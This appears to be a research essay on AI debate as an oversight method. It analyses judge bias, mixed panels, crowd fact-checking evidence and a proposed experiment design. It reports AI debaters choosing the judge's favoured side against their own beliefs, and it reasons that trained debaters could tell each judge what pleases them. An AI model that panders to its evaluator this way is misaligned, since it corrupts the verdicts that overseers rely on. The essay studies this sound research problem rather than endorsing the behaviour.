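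A developer who wants correct verdicts may not mind if a persona-based judge makes different mistakes from real sceptics. But someone who uses such judges to predict how real sceptics will respond to a debate needs the mistakes to match, and in particular needs the AI judge to accept the same false claims. As with the human judges, overall accuracy can't establish that. The AI judge could reach 78.5% accuracy even if the persona had no effect on which claims it favoured, or if the persona gave it far more acceptance bias than real sceptics have.

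The first version of the paper also tested AI judges on climate claims, but about 80% of these were true, so a judge's accuracy on that set depends heavily on how readily it rates claims as true in general.

### When debaters choose which side to argue

In the experiments so far, researchers assigned each debater a side. If debaters can choose, the judge's opinions may affect which arguments get made. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested this with language models on subjective questions. The researchers measured each model's beliefs, described to it a judge whose views conflicted with those beliefs, and asked which side it preferred to defend. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

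If a judge favours one side, as the invented judge does, a debater that is trained to win and can choose its side has a reason to pick the one she favours, whatever it believes. Her bias would then harm the debate before she reads it, because the case against her view might come from a debater that doesn't believe it, or might not be made at all. A debater that doesn't believe its case may also argue it less well, since the models in the experiment were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

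However, in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs got higher ratings for quality. Persuading a judge evidently differs from impressing someone who compares arguments side by side, so a study that only asked people to rate arguments could reach the wrong conclusion about which debater would win.

When debaters spoke in turn, the second also had a significant advantage, which could easily be mistaken for a bias in the judge. If the debater arguing "true" always went second, judges would accept more claims, both true and false, and their measured threshold for accepting claims would fall even though their opinions played no part.

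Subjective questions suit the study's purpose because a model must have beliefs before it can argue against them. But these questions have no ground truth, so hits and false alarms can't be counted. The experiment shows that the judge's presumed views can draw debaters to her side. Measuring how much this would reduce the number of correct verdicts would require claims that are true or false.

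## What should a debate experiment with opinionated judges measure?

Rahman and colleagues evaluated debate by judges' accuracy, changes in their beliefs and how well their confidence matched their correctness. An experiment that includes both true and false claims favouring each side could also measure discernment and acceptance bias. These five outcomes measure different things, and each can mislead if researchers report it alone.

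### What each outcome can show

Most people ultimately want accuracy from a judge. Accuracy in an experiment predicts how often judges will be right later if the later claims resemble those in the experiment, but it may not carry over to a different mix of claims. For example, a judge with a d′ of 1.09, a threshold of −1 for congenial claims and a threshold of +1 for uncongenial ones would judge about 63% of a balanced set correctly. If 80% of the congenial claims and 20% of the uncongenial ones were true, her accuracy would be about 82%. With those base rates swapped, it would be about 45%.

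Discernment, measured by d′, shows whether the debate helped the judge tell true claims from false ones. This comes closest to testing the argument for debate, which is that falsehoods are easier to expose than to defend. But d′ can rise while the judge still rejects most of the true claims that count against her side.

Acceptance bias measures how much a claim's side still affects the verdict. A low score isn't always good, since a judge who tosses a coin has no acceptance bias. A confusing debate can also lower the score, because d′ and c are both measured in units of the random variation in how true a claim seems. If the debate doubled that variation and changed nothing else, the invented judge's acceptance bias would fall from 0.59 to 0.29, and her d′ would fall from 1.09 to 0.55. A reduction in acceptance bias is therefore an improvement only if discernment hasn't fallen too.

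Calibration, the match between confidence and correctness, helps a developer decide when to rely on a verdict and when to ask for another. However, someone who answers "50% sure" about every claim in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated but useless. Good calibration can also hide partisanship. If the invented judge reports 70% confidence in every verdict, she is well calibrated overall, because she is right 70% of the time. But she is right only 67% of the time when she accepts a congenial claim or rejects an uncongenial one, and 75% of the time otherwise. Researchers would notice this difference only if they checked the two groups separately.

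Belief change shows whether the debate influenced judges, but it is easy to misread because people who start out wrong have more room to improve. If they answered at random the second time, about half would end up right. A study that recruits people for their mistaken beliefs could therefore report an improvement that is only noise. Belief change also doesn't count right answers that judges keep, and keeping them was debate's main advantage over consultancy in Rahman and colleagues' data.

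### Can a mixed panel cancel the bias?

A good argument for making discernment the main outcome is that a developer can recruit judges from both sides and let their biases offset each other, but can't get discernment from a panel whose members have none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* quotes psychologists who describe a similar intuition that individual biases and errors tend to cancel out when people's judgments are combined.

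The judge with thresholds of −1 and +1 shows how this could work. Suppose every judge on a panel has her d′ and her thresholds, but half belong to the other side. The table gives the share of judges who accept a typical claim:

| | Judges it suits | Other judges | Evenly mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | 93.9% | 32.5% | 63.2% |
| **False claim** | 67.5% | 6.1% | 36.8% |

A panel of 50 judges who all come from the side that a false claim favors would accept it by majority vote about 99% of the time. A panel with 25 judges from each side would accept the same claim less than 1% of the time.

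The one-sided panel also tends to reject true claims that don't suit it. As it grows, its accuracy on typical claims in a balanced set approaches 50%, which is worse than any of its members would do alone, because their acceptance bias of 2 is larger than their d′. A one-sided panel of judges like the invented judge, with a bias of 0.59 and the same d′, would get typical claims right.

The mix doesn't have to be exact. With the percentages in the table, a false claim wins a majority only when more than about 71% of the judges come from the side it suits. But cancelling a bias this way makes the vote closer, so more biased judges need a larger panel. For a 5% chance of accepting a typical false claim, a mixed panel needs roughly 13 judges if they are unbiased, 21 if their thresholds are ±1, and 86 if their thresholds are ±2.

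### The assumptions behind the panel

The calculation assumes that judges make independent errors, but some false claims sound plausible to everyone. If a false claim seems more than 0.55 standard deviations truer than a typical false claim, most of an evenly mixed panel will accept it, however many judges there are. If believability varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 14% of false claims are that plausible. Higher discernment would reduce this share.

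Debate could make judges' errors more alike, because if every judge reads the same transcript, a weak reply from the honest debater misleads them all. Discussion among judges could have a similar effect. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of crowdsourced notes on the social network X, cites an argument that consensus-based moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority view.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides have equal and opposite biases. If one side has biased thresholds of ±1 and the other has a neutral threshold, 48% of a mixed panel will accept a typical false claim that suits the biased side, so only a narrow majority will judge it correctly. A leniency that both sides share is worse, because balancing the panel can't remove any of it.

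Workers in the crowdsourcing study *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) showed such leniency, on average rating statements as truer than the ground truth warranted. Republicans and very conservative workers did so more than others, and the tendency seemed particularly strong for statements that fitted a worker's politics. Biases differed in size between political groups and were not simply opposite.

### How well do politically balanced crowds check facts?

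Crowds of lay fact-checkers are the closest real test of the panel argument. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched and rated the same articles. When the publisher's name was shown, the average rating of a politically balanced crowd of 22 correlated at 0.66 with the professionals' average rating. The professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another.

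This comparison is slightly biased in the crowd's favor, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single one and so is easier to match. By a rough calculation, the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker would be about 0.57, which is still impressive for people who hadn't read the articles.

Allen and colleagues also found that all-Democrat crowds of 26 agreed with the fact-checkers more than all-Republican crowds did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds did. They suggest that if partisans distort their ratings, the distortion will probably be symmetric and cancel out, but they didn't test whether it is symmetric.

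*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported a less encouraging result for 135 popular stories, which ordinary people and professionals judged within 72 hours of publication. According to the same researchers' Tech Policy Press article, *A Modest Ox*, crowds using simple voting rules matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, whether the crowds were ideologically balanced or randomly selected. The benchmark for one professional was 72.8%.

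Godel's team used only very recent stories from low-quality news sources and showed people the full article, while many of the stories in the other study were months or years old, so the facts were better established. A balanced crowd is therefore not reliable in every setting, and debates about new or obscure questions may resemble the harder setting in Godel's study.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, used articles from both studies. For each of 368 articles, they collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives under each of three conditions: just reading the article, searching for evidence themselves, or reviewing links that others had found. Four journalists also rated the articles, and the researchers scored lay panels and panels of journalists against a journalist who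 wasn't on the panel.

When people did their own research, about 15 lay raters from the mixed pool predicted a journalist's rating as well as three other journalists did. Seven liberals also matched the three journalists, but 18 conservatives did not. The mixed panel didn't beat both one-sided panels, as it should have if balancing only cancelled two opposite biases. Liberals may have judged these articles better, or the journalists may have shared some of the liberals' leanings. Resnick and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

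A rating can be modeled as the truth plus a group offset plus an individual's noise. Averaging ratings from more people in one group reduces only the noise. Adding another group helps cancel the offset if the new group's offset points the other way.

Liberals and conservatives agreed with each other most when they reviewed links that others had found, but panels of five or more matched journalists' judgments better when each person had searched alone. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same links may have led people to make the same mistakes. Judges who all read the same debate could also make the same mistakes.

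These studies support using mixed panels, but they don't show that acceptance bias cancels out. Correlations wouldn't change if one party rated every article a point higher, and none of the three studies estimated each side's thresholds for congenial and uncongenial claims. Still, most people have some discernment to contribute. In the 22 papers for which Pfänder and Altay had raw data, about 80% of 42,074 participants rated true news as more accurate than false news.

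### When bias needs measuring too

Gawronski and colleagues argue in their framework for misinformation interventions that discernment shouldn't be the only target. They expect acceptance bias to matter more for contentious topics and in polarized societies, and discernment to matter more where people know little. Debates on contested claims before opinionated judges fit the first description, and in several situations a mixed panel can't be relied on to remove the judges' bias.

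A single judge has nobody to offset her bias. A one-sided panel has the same problem, and adding more judges can make it worse. An uneven panel is easier to correct. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) averaged the ratings within each party and then averaged the two results, so the larger party didn't count for more. But this method needs enough people from the smaller party to give a stable average, and it left out independents.

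Unequal base rates also matter, as the example of 82% and 45% accuracy shows. A mixed panel doesn't completely solve this, because if one side's claims really are true more often, a panel that cancels every difference in thresholds loses useful information.

Debaters that know a judge's leaning may exploit it, and the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tended to choose the judge's side. Rahman and colleagues compared personas known to the debaters with unknown ones only by accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether knowing the persona led debaters to increase the judge's acceptance bias. If tailored arguments moved a mixed panel's thresholds from ±1 to ±2, the share of judges accepting a typical false claim would rise from 37% to 47%.

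Bias matters in training too, even if a developer recruits equal numbers of judges from both sides. If one judge decides each debate and the developer rewards the winner, a biased verdict affects the training before any other judge can offset it. A debater that can infer a judge's politics from her questions could learn to tell each side what it likes to hear. This is reasoning, not an experimental result. Allen and colleagues raise a related concern when they warn against using one fact-checker's ratings as ground truth for training models.

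### A design that measures both

Discernment seems the best main outcome when a mixed panel will combine its verdicts. In the other cases, acceptance bias deserves equal weight. Researchers don't have to choose between them, because a balanced experiment estimates both from the same verdicts. None of the debate studies discussed here has used the following design, which is a proposal assembled from parts of existing ones:

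- Use equal numbers of true and false claims favouring each side. People from both sides who won't act as judges should rate which side each claim favours, before the experiment starts.
- Randomly assign each judge and claim to debate, consultancy or no adviser. Each judge should see a claim only once, and the same claims should appear under every protocol.
- In consultancy, have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time within each of the four kinds of claim. In debate, vary which side speaks last, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found an advantage for the second speaker.
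- Record a verdict and a confidence rating before and after. The confidence scale should run from 50% to 100%, to avoid the ambiguous low ratings in Rahman and colleagues' study.
- Generate several debates about each claim, so that the result doesn't depend on one good or bad transcript.

People with no adviser should spend about as long on each claim as the other participants do. Otherwise, an improvement after debate could come from extra thought or from answering the question a second time. Researchers can also use the confidence ratings and first verdicts to report calibration and belief change, with the reservations above.

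To test whether debaters exploit a judge's partisan bias, researchers could tell them the judge's political side in half the debates. Higher acceptance bias in those debates would suggest that the debaters had used the information, even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Adding the protocol to the model

The basic probit model predicts acceptance from truth (T) and congeniality (G), both coded as ±½. To compare debate with no adviser, let P be 1 for debate and 0 for no adviser:

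P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1T + b2G + b3TG + b4P + b5PT + b6PG + b7PTG)

*Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making*, a study of brain activity and perception, used an equation of this shape, with a stimulus, two other predictors and all their interactions. The first four coefficients here describe judges with no adviser. The other four describe what debate changes:

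| Coefficient | Effect of debate |
|---|---|
| **b4** | Change in general readiness to accept claims |
| **b5**, protocol × truth | Change in average d′ |
| **b6**, protocol × congeniality | Change in acceptance bias |
| **b7**, protocol × truth × congeniality | Change in the d′ gap between congenial and uncongenial claims |

A negative b6 means that debate reduced a bias towards congenial claims. A positive b7 means that debate improved discernment more for congenial claims than for uncongenial ones. Consultancy needs its own indicator and four coefficients. The difference between its b5 and the b5 for debate shows which protocol improves discernment more.

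Researchers can also use graded answers. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used an ordinal probit model for three levels of certainty, which estimates several cut-offs but still gives one d′.

The statistical model should let the effects of congeniality and the protocol vary across both judges and claims. In *Something's different*, which used an unrelated detection task, items accounted for 17% of the variation in accuracy and participants for 19%. Those figures may not apply to debates, but they show why using many judges can't make up for using only a few claims.

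### How many judges and claims?

The researchers should first decide what size of bias is too small to matter. Suppose they choose 0.2. A judge with that bias, a d′ of 1.09 and a neutral general threshold accepts 33% of false congenial claims and 26% of false uncongenial ones. Some developers might want a stricter limit.

The researchers could call the bias negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lay between −0.2 and 0.2. This is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one that the bias is above −0.2 and one that it is below 0.2. If the true bias were zero, they would need about 1,500 independent verdicts under one protocol for an 80% chance of showing that it is negligible. At 11 minutes per session, that is about 275 hours of judging. To show that debate and another protocol differ in bias by less than 0.2, they would need about 6,000 verdicts in total.

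Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions for each protocol. Even with a balanced design, the 95% interval for the difference in bias would have been about ±0.35, before allowing for differences between judges and claims. A study of that size could detect a large change in bias but couldn't show that bias was unchanged.

Verdicts from the same judge or about the same claim aren't independent, so those totals are minimums. If bias varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.7, roughly as the scores did in Hubeny and colleagues' political study, the test above needs at least 105 judges, however many verdicts each one gives. If bias varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.4, the test also needs at least 35 claims. In practice, the test would need more of both because these sources of error add up.

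An average bias of zero could also hide strong biases in opposite directions. That may be acceptable for a panel but not for a single judge, so researchers should report how much bias varies between judges as well as the average.

### Two ways to reach 70% accuracy

Suppose judges with no adviser have a discernment (d′) of 1.09 and thresholds of −1 and +1, which give an acceptance bias of 2. In two hypothetical experiments, debate raises their accuracy from 63% to 70%. In experiment A, debate reduces the bias to 0.59 and leaves d′ unchanged. In experiment B, it raises d′ to 1.67 and leaves the bias at 2.

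| | No adviser | Debate, experiment A | Debate, experiment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True congenial claims accepted** | 94% | 80% | 97% |
| **False congenial claims accepted** | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| **True uncongenial claims accepted** | 33% | 60% | 43% |
| **False uncongenial claims accepted** | 6% | 20% | 3% |
| **Accuracy** | 63% | 70% | 70% |

In the extended model, b5 is 0 and b6 is −1.41 in experiment A, while b5 is 0.57 and b6 is 0 in experiment B. The other two protocol coefficients, b4 and b7, are zero in both. Reporting only accuracy would not distinguish the two experiments.

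They have quite different implications for a developer who wants to use panels. Assume again that claims vary in believability with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each panel is large enough for individual noise to average out. The panels would be right about these shares of a balanced set:

| | One-sided panel | Evenly mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| **No adviser** | 59% | 86% |
| **Debate, experiment A** | 82% | 86% |
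| **Debate, experiment B** | 68% | 95% |

(The one-sided panel with no adviser does better than the 50% given earlier because it gets some of the less typical claims right.)

Debate in experiment A makes no difference to the large mixed panel, because the bias it removes already cancelled out across the panel's judges. It could still save money by allowing a smaller panel. Debate in experiment B reduces the mixed panel's errors from 14% to 5%, because the judges are less likely to believe the same plausible falsehoods. With a one-sided panel, the developer would do better to use the kind of debate in experiment A, because the judges in experiment B tell true claims from false ones much better than before, but most of them still accept a typical false claim that suits their side.
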